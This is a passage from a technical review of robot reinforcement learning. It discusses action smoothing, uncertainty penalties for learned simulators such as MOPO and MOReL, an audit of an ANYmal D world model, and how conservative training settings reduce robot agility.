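The Jacobian is K, which the network has already computed. The tests used a simulated humanoid that imitates recorded human motion, with a policy rate of 30 Hz. The table shows the share of the commands' energy above 10 Hz, which the paper describes as unnaturally fast for a person. The two middle columns show results for a more common method, which lowers the reward when consecutive actions differ.

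| Motion | No smoothing | Moderate penalty on changes | Strong penalty on changes | Jacobian penalty with the matrix policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8.8% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Table-tennis footwork | 27.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Backflip | 26.6% | 2.8% | failed to learn | 8.7% |

The Jacobian penalty used the same weight for every motion, while the best weight for the ordinary penalty depended on the motion. Using one weight is a practical advantage because too strong a penalty on command changes can teach a robot to stand still. The backflip result is weaker, perhaps because a flip needs rapid command changes even when nothing disturbs the robot.

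Policies trained this way also ran on a real Spot robot, which hopped while making table-tennis strokes with its arm, but the paper gives no measurements from the robot. It measures smoothness in simulation and doesn't test whether the policies exploit the simulator. The penalty also wouldn't prevent some exploits, such as shaking a foot in a fixed rhythm, because it limits how strongly actions depend on the robot's state, not how fast they change over time.

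### Learning from smoothed actions

A filter causes delay because it can use only past actions. With future actions as well, it could centre its average on the present and avoid the delay. *ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) does this with actions recorded during training, where the later ones are already known. An ordinary policy learns the task, a Savitzky-Golay filter smooths each recorded action using the actions before and after it, and a second network learns to output the smoothed action from the current observation alone. After training, only the second network controls the vehicle.

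In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the second network reduced steering jitter by a factor of 14 to 21, depending on the measure, but its reward was 6.3% lower. In a matched comparison, ZAPS-DA reduced jitter by a factor of 14.7, while an older method that adds smoothness penalties to the policy's own training reduced it by a factor of at most 3.2. Shamass calculates that an ordinary moving average would need a delay of about 0.84 seconds to make the steering equally smooth.

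Safety is the main concern. In the matched comparison, the smoothed policy's crash rate was 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points higher than the original's, with an increase for all three training seeds. Shamass treats the increase as real and attributes it to smoothing away sudden braking. Another experiment supports this explanation, as widening the throttle filter from 7 to 17 actions raised the crash rate from 15% to 39% and cut the share of trips that reached their destination from 81% to 55%. Smooth commands therefore still conflict with quick reactions even when the delay is removed.

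In a second simulator, where one car follows another, the two policies earned about the same reward, but the smoothed policy failed in one of 150 episodes and the original in three. Shamass measured jitter and driving performance, not exploitation, and tested nothing on hardware.

Shamass also offers a different explanation for jitter. A vehicle's inertia averages out rapid steering, so a jittery command and a smooth one with the same average produce almost the same motion. They therefore earn almost the same reward, and training doesn't push the policy towards the smooth one. This kind of jitter earns nothing extra in the simulator, so it isn't exploitation, but it can still wear out a real steering motor.

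If the jitter earns reward from a simulator error, ZAPS-DA has the same weakness as a filter added only on the robot. The original policy trains without smoothing, so it can learn behaviour that depends on the exploit, and the second network then learns a smoother version of that behaviour.

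## Uncertainty penalties in learned simulators

An uncertainty penalty subtracts reward wherever a learned simulator is likely to be wrong. Unlike filters and torque limits, it does not restrict what a policy can command. In experiments with the four-legged robot ANYmal D, policies exploited the learned simulator when the penalty was too small and stood still when it was too large. A value in between worked, but it may not suit another learned simulator, even one for the same robot.

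### Where the data run out

A physics engine applies the same equations in every situation, while a learned simulator is a network trained only on recorded states, commands and the states that followed. Its predictions are usually good when the recording contains many similar examples. The network still outputs a next state when there are no similar examples, but its training did nothing to make that prediction accurate.

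Suppose that in the training data, the robot never walked faster than 1 m/s, and longer steps always made it faster. A network trained on this data could continue the trend and predict 3 m/s for steps so long that the real robot would fall. A policy trained on the network's predictions is likely to learn those long steps.

The errors also compound, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. One bad prediction can put the simulated robot in a state unlike any in the recording, where the next prediction will probably be worse. Singh found that, in the three rebuilt simulators whose policies all fell, the policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a policy that walks well. The ratio was 1.9 for a policy trained in the original simulator.

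More data helps, but it can't cover everything. Dividing the range of each of 12 joints into just three parts gives 531,441 combinations. An hour of recording at 50 Hz contains 180,000 steps, too few to include every combination even once.

### MOPO step by step

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced the penalty that most later work builds on. Their method trains a policy from a fixed recording, without further access to the robot:

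1. Train several neural networks on the same recording, each from a different random start. Engineers call such a group an ensemble. Each network predicts the next state and reward as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread.
2. Pick a recorded state and let the current policy act from there in the learned simulator for a few steps.
3. At each imagined step, compute an uncertainty u. MOPO uses the largest spread that any of the networks predicts.
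4. Replace the reward r with r − λu, where the weight λ sets how strongly uncertainty counts.
5. Update the policy on a mix of recorded and imagined steps, and repeat from step 2.

The penalty makes the learned simulator pessimistic, much as low friction does in a physics engine, but the degree of pessimism varies with the state and the command.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 sets of recorded data from robots simulated in MuJoCo, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, the method it extends, which has no penalty. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12 datasets, though results varied a lot between training runs. The exception was a mix of expert and weaker data from the one-legged Hopper, on which MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0.

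The penalty mattered most when the task differed from the recorded one. In one test, the data came from a four-legged Ant learning to run straight ahead, and the new reward was for running at an angle of 30°. MBPO had a return of 14 and MOPO had 2,531. The best recorded run would have had 2,312 under the new reward, so the penalty didn't simply make the policy copy the data. The paper reports these returns in the true environment but doesn't compare them with the imagined returns, so they don't give an exploitation gap.

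### The guarantee and its assumption

MOPO comes with a proof that the policy it finds can't be much worse than certain other policies. Let J(π) be the real return of a policy π, Ĵ(π) its return in the learned simulator without the penalty, and U(π) the uncertainty it is expected to add up along its imagined path, discounted like the reward. The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the simulator's error in every state and for every action. With a large enough λ, it follows that

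|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ λU(π)

for every policy. Call the trained policy π̂. If training works perfectly, π̂ has the highest penalised return, so for any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − λU(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

The first step holds because the simulator overestimates the return of π̂ by at most λU(π̂). The second holds because π̂ has the highest penalized return in the simulator. The third holds because the simulator underestimates the return of π by at most λU(π). The real return of π̂ is therefore at least the largest value of J(π) − 2λU(π) over all policies.

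The policy that collected the data has a small U, so π̂ should be about as good as that policy or better. The first step also means that the penalised return never exceeds the real return, so under the assumption a policy can't benefit from the simulator's errors.

But the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. When u measures how far the predicted probabilities of the next state are from the true ones, the proof sets

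λ = γ × largest reward / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 99 and no policy can earn more than 100. If u is only 0.01 at every step, U adds up to 1 and the term 2λU is 198. The proof then guarantees only that the return is above some negative number, which is true of any policy.

The assumption is also hard to meet. Nobody can check u against the true error in states the robot never visited. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical u is not guaranteed to meet the assumption, and they treat λ as a setting to tune.

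### How λ changes the choice

Take a robot with two possible actions, a familiar trot and an unfamiliar leap. The numbers are invented.

| | Simulated reward | Uncertainty u | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 10 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Leap | 14 | 5 | 6 |

The penalised reward is 10 − λ for the trot and 14 − 5λ for the leap.

| λ | Trot | Leap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | leap |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 | leap |
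| 1 | 9 | 9 | tie |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | trot |

When λ is below 1, the policy leaps and earns a real reward of 6, although the simulator predicts 14. Above 1, it trots and earns 9.5. At λ = 2, the penalties for trotting and leaping (2 and 10) exceed the simulator's errors (0.5 and 8), so the guarantee applies and the real reward must be at least 9.5 − 4 = 5.5.

If the robot has a third option, standing still, with a reward of 4 and no uncertainty, it stops moving once λ exceeds 6, because standing still then scores higher than the trot.

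If every u were half as large, doubling λ would restore the same choices, so an error in the overall scale of u does no harm. But an error in the ranking of the u values can be harmful. For example, if all the networks made the same mistake about the leap and its u were 1, its penalised reward would be 14 − λ, which is higher than the trot's at any λ.

### MOReL's cut-off

Kidambi and colleagues published a related method, MOReL, in the same year, which uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) explains that when the simulator's error exceeds the threshold, the imagined robot enters a state with a negative reward and can't leave, which in effect ends the episode with a penalty. Because the true error is unknown, MOReL in practice uses the largest difference between any two networks'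 predictions.

With a threshold of 3, the leap in the example would end the episode and the trot would carry no penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. A threshold would rule out a gait with one brief, unfamiliar moment per stride, but it would let a policy exploit any error that stays just below it without losing reward.

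Published scores don't show whether MOReL or MOPO is better. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, MOReL averages 64.4 and MOPO 36.7, but MOReL's scores come from a later version of the datasets, in which the recorded behaviour is better.

### Which penalty tracks the error best

Lu and colleagues compared six ways of computing u. In their main test, which targeted exploitation, they trained policies in learned simulators without any penalty and picked the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most. They then ran each imagined state and action through MuJoCo for one step to get the correct outcome. A good penalty is large where the simulator's prediction was far from that outcome. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error, which is 1 if ranking the steps by penalty gives the same order as ranking them by error.

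| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the whole ensemble | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble's standard deviation combines the spread that each network predicts with the disagreement between their means. It slightly outperformed the other penalties and changed least when the team added networks, which makes λ easier to tune. The last two penalties are poor choices for these data.

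On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error on recorded data from other policies, but only 0.61 on the exploiting policies. The penalty was therefore less reliable on the policies it is meant to guard against, and the same could be true of the other uncertainty penalties.

The penalties were better at detecting wrong predictions than unfamiliar states, and were sometimes small far from any recorded data. A small penalty there is useful if the predictions are right, because the policy can then learn something the recorded data doesn't contain.

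The best penalty weight, λ, varied widely. Lu and colleagues ran an automated search over the penalty, its weight, the number of networks and the length of the imagined paths. The search selected the standard deviation for six of the 12 datasets, with weights from 0.99 to 37. The settings it found gave an average score of 65.2, compared with 34.2 for Lu and colleagues' own run of MOPO. It often selected imagined paths of more than 30 steps, whereas MOPO had used at most five. Longer paths contain more errors, but if the penalty catches those errors, the policy can practise more of its own behaviour.

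On a robot, such a search would require training a policy for every candidate λ and testing it outside the learned simulator. Adjusting λ automatically during training towards a fixed target takes less work. Lu and colleagues averaged 49.0, still well above MOPO, when they used the same target, penalty and 20-step paths for every dataset.

### Noise in the penalty itself

Some later methods penalise uncertainty about the future return instead of uncertainty about the next state. A robot may be unsure exactly where its foot will land but still be able to predict the return, because every likely position is equally good. MOBILE, a 2023 method by Sun and colleagues, draws ten possible next states from the learned simulator, estimates the return from each, and uses the variance of those estimates as the penalty.

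Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) argue in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that random sampling makes uncertainty penalties too noisy. They say the noise slows learning and forces engineers to use larger safety margins, which restrict the policy more than necessary.

If the ten estimates follow a normal distribution, the variance calculated from them will be below 37% of its true value about one time in 20. An engineer would have to multiply λ by about 2.7 to make the penalty large enough 95% of the time, and the penalty would then be too large at most of the other steps.

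Akgül and colleagues calculate the variance without sampling. They treat the next state as a normal distribution and calculate the mean and variance of each layer's output in the network that estimates future return. The most common type of layer keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The method treats that output as another normal distribution and continues to the next layer. This takes two passes through the network, compared with ten for MOBILE.

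They report shorter training times on a large set of benchmark tasks, with about the same final performance. The objection also applies less to penalties such as MOPO's, which come directly from the networks' outputs and need no sampling.

### The penalty on ANYmal D

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applies the idea to legged robots. It builds on the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator that takes the last 32 states and commands as input and is trained to predict eight steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in. The paper gives this simulator five output layers, or heads, each trained to predict the next state. The simulator's prediction is the average of the five, and u is their disagreement. PPO then trains the policy on 4,096 robots simulated in parallel by this model, each for 100 steps (two seconds) per update.

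The team trained policies for ANYmal D with different values of λ and tested them in what the paper calls the real dynamics, which is probably a physics simulator used in place of the robot.

| λ | In the learned simulator | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | high reward | unstable walking, collisions or no walking |
| 1.0 | reward rose steadily, uncertainty stayed under control | walked and followed commands |
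| 2.0 or more | stayed where uncertainty was low | stood still or barely moved |

The trot-and-leap example follows this pattern and provides some of the most direct evidence for any conservative setting. The team changed only λ and compared imagined with tested reward, so the results show exploitation disappearing as the penalty grows. The team plotted the rewards but didn't state the size of the gap between them. The usable range is narrow, since λ = 0.5 was too small and λ = 2.0 too large.

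A wider comparison tested policies trained for three simulated robots from four kinds of recorded data. The penalty helped most with walking, where policies trained without it collided and fell. A robot arm that only had to reach for targets did not need the penalty when the data covered enough of its movements.

For the hardware test, the real ANYmal D walked for about an hour under an existing policy, following random speed commands that kept it inside a safety boundary. Li and colleagues trained a new policy from the recorded data and ran it on the robot. They believe it is the first walking policy trained entirely offline with a learned simulator and deployed on hardware. They show the result in a video but report no speeds, tracking errors or count of falls.

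The paper presents the method as a way to do without a physics simulator, but according to its appendix, training on the real data alone gave reasonable results but wasn't fully stable. The real recording had no labels for when the feet and knees touched the ground, and the reward depends on those contacts. Adding data from a physics simulator, which does record contacts, made training more stable.

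### Good ranking, wrong size

In an audit of this system from November 2026, Singh found that disagreement between the five heads ranked the errors well in the simulator that the developers released, with a rank correlation of +0.90 after 100 imagined steps. Part of this correlation is easy to achieve, because errors grow along any imagined path, so anything else that grows with time will correlate with them. When Singh compared only predictions at the same depth in the same path, the correlation was +0.42, which is still useful.

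The heads' disagreement underestimated the size of the prediction errors. If the heads' standard deviation for a joint angle is 0.1° and the estimate is well calibrated, the true angle should be within 0.1° of the prediction about 68% of the time. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of outcomes were within one standard deviation. Singh calculated how much larger the disagreement would have to be for 68% of outcomes to fall within that range.

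| Imagined steps | Multiply the disagreement by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 31 |
| 368 | 42 |

The factor grows along the path, so a fixed λ can't absorb it as it could a constant factor. The right weight at step 100 is about 4.7 times the right weight at the first step. A fixed λ therefore penalizes small errors early in the path too heavily relative to large ones later.

Singh found three reasons why the five heads' disagreement understated the simulator's error. The heads disagreed too little even one step ahead. They share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. And at every step the simulator feeds all five heads the same average prediction, which keeps their differences from building up. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. Scaling the disagreement separately for each number of steps ahead brought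 coverage within ten percentage points of 68%, though very large errors remained more common than predicted. Nobody has yet tested whether either change leads to better policies.

MOPO's original u would have done worse here. Each head also predicts its own spread σ, but the training code draws a random sample from the predicted bell curve and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. For a predicted mean μ, the average penalty is

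(μ − y)² + σ²

The training loss is smallest when the predicted spread, σ, is zero, however noisy the robot is, so training drives σ towards zero. At 100 steps, σ was about 12,000 times smaller than the error. The loss formula would produce such low values for any robot, but Li and colleagues took them as a sign that the robot's motion has little randomness.

The paper defines the penalty as a variance, but the released code uses a standard deviation, which one of the developers confirmed was the intention. Halving the disagreement halves the standard deviation but cuts the variance to a quarter. Using the published λ = 1.0 with the paper's formula will therefore give a different penalty from the one in the code.

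### Simulators trained from scratch

The three rebuilt simulators whose policies always fell each had a single network and no uncertainty penalty, so they show the kind of failure the penalty should prevent. Singh then rebuilt the simulator from the same 200 seconds of recorded walking, with five heads and the penalty. One policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

Li and colleagues' real recording has no falls either, but they say this makes simulation easier, because the simulator has to be accurate only for normal walking and the penalty keeps the policy there. Singh's single-network simulators, however, predicted at most 12% of real falls, even when given the true motion just before the fall. Fall-free data may be enough while the penalty keeps the policy close to that data, but if the policy strays, falling won't reduce its reward in the simulator.

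Singh also generated a broader dataset of 6 million MuJoCo steps that included poor policies and random motion. The policy trained in the resulting simulator learned to end its imagined episodes as fast as possible, shortening them from 228 steps to one. While a good policy walked, the heads of the from-scratch simulators disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04 on average, compared with 0.46 in the released simulator. With the same λ, the penalties for walking exceeded the rewards, so the policy scored higher by ending the episode.

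An obvious remedy is to reduce λ in proportion, to about a quarter for a disagreement of 2.04, or to tune it automatically as Lu and colleagues did, but Singh tested neither. Singh also found later that the simulators' training had weighted the robot's state variables badly and covered only about a tenth of the data. The failure therefore shows that λ doesn't transfer between simulators, but it is weak evidence against broader data.

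Making the simulator more accurate didn't reliably help either. Singh trained 18 copies of the released simulator a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted MuJoCo's physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. The best warning came from taking a policy already known to walk and running it in each copy. How well the policy followed commands and how much the copy's heads disagreed during the run each had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked in MuJoCo. The test takes little computation, but it requires a working policy, and it may only measure how far each copy has moved from the original.

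The audit has one author, covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and uses no hardware. The recording is simulated, and the released simulator may have been trained on it, which would inflate the +0.90. Singh built the MuJoCo test model by hand and trained each policy for only 500 updates, so even the best policies often fell. The findings about the size of the disagreement are the most reliable, because they don't depend on the policies or the MuJoCo model.

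### Training the simulator against the policy

An uncertainty penalty leaves the simulator's errors in place and steers the policy around them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes to remove the errors that policies can exploit. It treats training as a game between a simulator M̂ and an adversary that chooses a policy π:

minimise over M̂ the maximum over π of |real return of π − return of π in M̂|

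The adversary looks for the policy whose return the simulator gets most wrong, and the simulator then learns to predict that return better. Ordinary training minimises the average prediction error, so a simulator can be right 99% of the time and still contain one bad transition that a policy learns to repeat, which the adversary would use first.

The paper proves that finding the worst policy amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward, which is higher where the simulator's one-step predictions are worse, as estimated by a second network. The same algorithms that exploit a simulator can therefore be used to search for its errors.

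In the trot-and-leap example, the simulator is wrong by 0.5 about the trot and by 8 about the leap, so the adversary leaps. After training on data from real leaps, the simulator predicts a reward of about 6 for the leap instead of 14, and a policy trained without any penalty chooses the trot. Real data is better than a penalty when the leap is actually good. If the leap's real reward were 13, a policy trained with a penalty of λ = 2 would still reject it, while a policy trained in the corrected simulator could choose it.

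The drawback is that someone has to collect those data. The adversary picks behaviour that the simulator predicts badly, and on a legged robot that will often mean falling. Offline methods such as MOPO exist partly to avoid such trials. The objective also counts underestimates, so the simulator may be fitted partly to policies that policy training would never choose.

The experiments used a controlled two-dimensional scenario, not a robot. The method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for the policy's return, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best real performance.

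## When conservative settings make robots over-cautious

ANYmal D stood still when its uncertainty penalty was too large. Other conservative settings can also make a robot slower, stiffer or less active than it needs to be. This can happen in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. The setting may rule out a motion that the robot could perform. It may allow the motion but make it so hard to discover that the robot only learns to stand still. Or the policy may learn to withstand conditions that never occur on the real robot, and perform worse as a result.

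### Motions that a setting rules out

Jumping shows how much a modest margin can cost. Suppose a robot of mass m crouches, then pushes on the ground with a constant force F while its body rises by a distance d. Gravity pulls down with a force mg throughout, so the body leaves the ground with energy (F − mg)d. It then rises until mgh equals that energy, which gives a jump height of

h = (F/mg − 1)d

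A robot that pushes off with a force F of three times its weight (3mg) over a distance d jumps to a height of 2d. Capping the force at 80% lowers F to 2.4mg and the height to 1.4d, so a 20% margin reduces the height by 30%. The robot still needs the same force to support its weight, so the whole cut comes out of the force left for jumping. Weaker robots lose a larger share of their jump height because they have less force to spare.

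| Full push force | Height at full force | Height at 80% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5mg | 4d | 3d | 25% |
| 3mg | 2d | 1.4d | 30% |
| 2mg | 1d | 0.6d | 40% |
| 1.5mg | 0.5d | 0.2d | 60% |
| 1.25mg | 0.25d | 0 | 100% |

The effects of margins on several settings multiply. If the engineer also narrows the joint ranges, shortening the stroke to 0.8d, the robot that pushed with 3mg jumps 1.4 × 0.8d = 1.12d, which is 44% less than the 2d it jumps without margins.

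The same happens when several margins affect one quantity. Suppose an engineer reduces the available force by 10% for a low battery, 10% for hot motors and 10% for variation between motors. Each margin alone would reduce the robot's jump height by 15%. Together they leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the force and reduce the jump height by 41%.

This total protects against all three problems being at their worst together. If each has a one in ten chance of being that bad and they are independent, this happens one time in a thousand. For independent errors of similar size, a common engineering rule takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a combined margin of √3 × 10% = 17% and a loss of 26%. But a long run both drains the battery and heats the motors, so those two margins shouldn't be treated as independent.

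Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025), in *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*, give a rare measurement of how much fixed limits reduce a robot's performance. Their 14.5 kg four-legged robot, Jumper, has leg motors with a peak torque of 24.8 N·m, which they capped at 18 N·m for safety. A preprogrammed jump at the capped torque reached 1.075 m. Simulations suggested that the robot could reach 1.42 m with full torque, stiffer PD gains and a looser command filter. These heights appear to be measured from the floor to the body. If so, subtracting the standing height of 0.35 m gives rises of 0.73 and 1.07 m, which means the limits reduced the rise by about 32%.

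The learned policy reached 1.01 m, or 94% of the preprogrammed jump, so training achieved nearly all the height the limits allowed. However, the comparison changes three settings at once and is between a real jump and a simulated one.

### Motions that training never finds

A conservative setting can also stop a robot from learning to jump, even when a good jump is possible under that setting. Suppose that standing still earns 10 points, a successful jump earns 30 and a failed one earns 5. Jumping scores higher than standing on average only if more than one attempt in five succeeds. If a quarter of early attempts succeed, they average 11.25 points and training moves towards jumping. If a tighter torque limit cuts the success rate to a tenth, they average 7.5 points and training moves towards standing. A practised jump would earn 30 points in both cases, but in the second the policy stops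 trying to jump before it has learned to do so reliably.

Several teams have seen this with jumping robots. In *ASAP* (2025), Gao, Xiao and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy athletes' movements. Policies learning to jump often failed early on and then stayed on the ground to avoid landing penalties. *Robust and Versatile Bipedal Jumping Control through Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a two-legged robot may just stand, or jump on the spot, because either behaviour quickly improves its return. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) describes the same risk for four-legged robots when rewards are poorly scaled, since standing keeps penalties low, such as the one for energy use.

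In these cases, the reward and the difficulty of the task caused the problem, not a conservative setting. But *Learning to Get Up* (2022) trained simulated characters to stand up after a fall and found that a conservative setting, low torque limits, can prevent them from discovering how. The characters could still learn low-energy ways of getting up that worked within the low limits if training started with high limits and reduced them gradually.

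### Protection against conditions that never occur

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest measurement of the third cause. It compares policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, trained with and without randomising the robot's mass, inertia, stiffness gain and latency (the delay between sensing and acting). Randomisation lowered the robot's top trotting speed by 18%, from 1.1 m/s to 0.9 m/s. The difference appeared both in simulation and on the real robot.

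They also trained policies to pace, a gait in which both legs on one side swing together. These policies received no measurement of the body's velocity. The table gives the largest disturbance they survived in simulation, with each value averaged over three policies.

| | Without randomisation | With randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 12 ms | 38 ms |
| Extra load | 18 kg | 9 kg |
| Sideways push | 22 N | 13 N |

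The real robot's latency was under 4 ms, so tolerating even 12 ms was more than three times what it needed. Randomisation roughly tripled this tolerance, but the policies became worse at carrying loads and withstanding pushes. Pacing policies failed on the real robot with or without randomisation. The robot often fell sideways without the velocity measurement, and randomisation could not make up for the missing information.

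These results concern randomisation, not fixed conservative settings. A randomised policy has to compromise between many simulators because it isn't told which one it is in, whereas a policy trained with one low friction value only has to work in one. The second policy may still be too cautious on the real floor, but the 18% loss cannot be used to estimate how much speed it would lose. No published experiment appears to vary one fixed conservative setting and measure the loss of agility on a real robot. Jumper comes closest, and the torque-limit experiments with simulated characters are consistent with its results.

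More recent work suggests that too little randomisation can be worse than too much. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the 100 kg humanoid TOCABI with three sets of randomisation ranges and tested the policies in a MuJoCo model with normal parameters.

| Ranges | Friction and mass | Longest delay | Error in forward speed |
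|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | ±40% | 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | ±60% | 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

They attribute the loss with wide ranges to conservative behaviour. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* makes the same general point and adds that overly broad ranges can slow training. The narrow policies probably did worst because they had adapted too closely to Isaac Gym, the simulator they trained in.

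The sizes of these errors are uncertain. Cha and colleagues report that in another test under normal conditions, randomised policies told to walk at 0.8 m/s averaged 0.42 m/s. That shortfall of 0.38 m/s doesn't fit an error of 0.201 m/s unless the tests differed.

### Telling the causes apart

An engineer can distinguish the causes with three experiments. The quickest is to relax the setting and rerun the trained policy unchanged. The second is to continue training with the setting relaxed. The third is to keep the original setting but start training from a demonstration, such as a recorded jump or a policy that already jumps.

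| Cause | Relax the setting, same policy | Continue training, setting relaxed | Start from a demonstration, setting unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion ruled out | improves if the policy was pressing against the limit | improves | the robot can't complete the motion |
| Motion never found | little change | may stay stuck | the robot learns the motion and keeps it |
| Unneeded protection | little change | improves, but tolerates less | the robot can do the motion, but training drifts back to the cautious one |

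The first experiment can miss a motion that the conservative setting rules out. A policy trained on a slippery floor will keep taking short steps on a floor with normal grip, because it has never learned to take long ones. The experiment works best for a torque cap or a clipped command, where the policy may already be commanding more than the limit allows.

The second needs a control: a copy of the policy trained for the same extra time with the setting unchanged, in case the policy only needed more training. PPO's random action noise is often small by the end of training, so a policy may also stay stuck because it no longer tries anything new. Raising the noise again helps rule this out.

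All the resulting policies should be tested in the reference simulation, because relaxing a setting can bring back the exploit it was meant to prevent. A policy that improves only in its training simulator is probably using that exploit.

### Speed the robot never had

A conservative setting may remove only simulated speed that the real robot never had, so a loss of speed in simulation doesn't prove that the setting is too cautious. In the jump example, suppose the simulator allows a push of 3mg but the real motors can produce only 2.4mg. Capping the simulated force at 80% lowers the simulated jump from 2d to 1.4d but doesn't reduce the real robot's jump. If the motors can produce 2.7mg, the real robot could jump 1.7d without the cap, so the cap reduces its jump by 0.3d, half the reduction in simulation.

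Gao and colleagues describe this situation using the example of a simulated robot that can jump only because the simulator overestimates its motors. The one-legged robot's front flip under a box-shaped torque limit was a measured case of this. Some of Jumper's missing height may also be unattainable on the real robot, since the 1.42 m figure comes from simulation.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found no speed gain from removing all randomisation and noise from training. The simulated bicycle was slightly slower without them, at 2.6 m/s, and its survival rate was similar. On the real bicycle, policies trained this way caused strong vibrations and instant falls. The small difference in speed means little because it comes from a single random seed, but the falls show that this robot needed the randomisation and noise in training.

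Laikago's loss was real, because the physical robot reached the higher speed.

### Making the motion easier to find

If a policy never discovers a motion, the engineer can start with loose settings and tighten them as the policy learns. Gao and colleagues did this with the rule that ends an episode when the robot strays too far from the motion it is copying. They tightened the tolerance from 1.5 m to 0.3 m so that the robot could learn to balance before it had to be accurate. This schedule resembles the torque-limit curriculum that Reda and colleagues suggest, although the tolerance isn't a guard against exploitation.

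*HuMBLE* (2026) instead waits until halfway through training its teacher policy to add random bumps to the simulated ground. The team introduced the bumps because the ankles were too stiff when the policy first ran on a G1. By the time the bumps were switched on, the teacher had learned the style of the human motions on a flat floor.

Tightening settings late doesn't always work, as Hu and colleagues found when they added joint friction after training their six-legged robot's policy. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) does the opposite. It starts a robot under a low torque limit, because the first policy may be unsafe, and then raises it. The paper notes that the policy may have to adapt to each new limit, which slows learning. Fewer, larger changes might save time, but each would be more likely to break the gait.

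Engineers can also keep the conservative settings and make the task easier to learn. If a jump has four stages and an untrained policy gets through each by luck one time in ten, it completes the whole jump once in 10,000 attempts. Starting episodes at random stages lets it practise landing without first having to take off. Olsen and colleagues started Jumper's episodes with the robot standing or squatting, in flight, just before touchdown and after landing. They also based rewards on the height or landing point predicted from the robot's motion in flight, so the policy could learn from a jump without finishing it.

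The reward formula can also help reduce over-caution. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* multiplies the positive rewards by a factor that shrinks as penalties grow, instead of subtracting the penalties. A clumsy jump then still gets a positive reward, whereas subtraction could make its total reward negative.

### Spending caution where knowledge is poor

If a policy is over-cautious because it was trained with protection it doesn't need, the engineer should find out which quantities are uncertain and protect only against those. Xie, Da and colleagues tested this with latency. Policies trained without randomisation failed when the delay exceeded 17 ms. A policy trained with only the latency randomised, up to 20 ms, still worked at 32 ms, both in simulation and on the robot. That would be useful on a robot with slow electronics, though it was unnecessary on Laikago.

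One recommendation is to add disturbances one at a time in simulation, find which plausible ones the policy can't survive, and randomise only those. For example, trotting policies trained without randomisation could carry an extra 9 kg, and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value, so randomising the mass would have added little.

The right settings differ between robots. The ankles of the humanoid Atlas R1 have high static friction, so *HuMBLE* randomised joint friction for that robot. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) found that randomising how much torque the motors deliver was particularly important for a two-legged robot stepping up 0.5 m, where the knee motor reaches its limit. Such a high step may require a torque margin that would be wasteful on flat ground.

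A restriction can also tighten only as the risk increases. Keeping every target position inside Jumper's joint range would have weakened its push near the ends of the range, unless the PD gains were very high. Olsen and colleagues instead used each joint's position and speed to estimate how soon it would reach the end of its range, and tightened the limits on its command only as that moment approached. The legs could then use nearly the maximum permitted torque throughout their range.

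### Keeping robustness while recovering performance

When a robot really does face varied conditions, the engineer may want to keep broad randomisation and win back some of the lost performance. Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, try this in two stages:

1. They train an ideal policy in a simulator with fixed physics, along with a network that predicts the robot's next observation under that policy.
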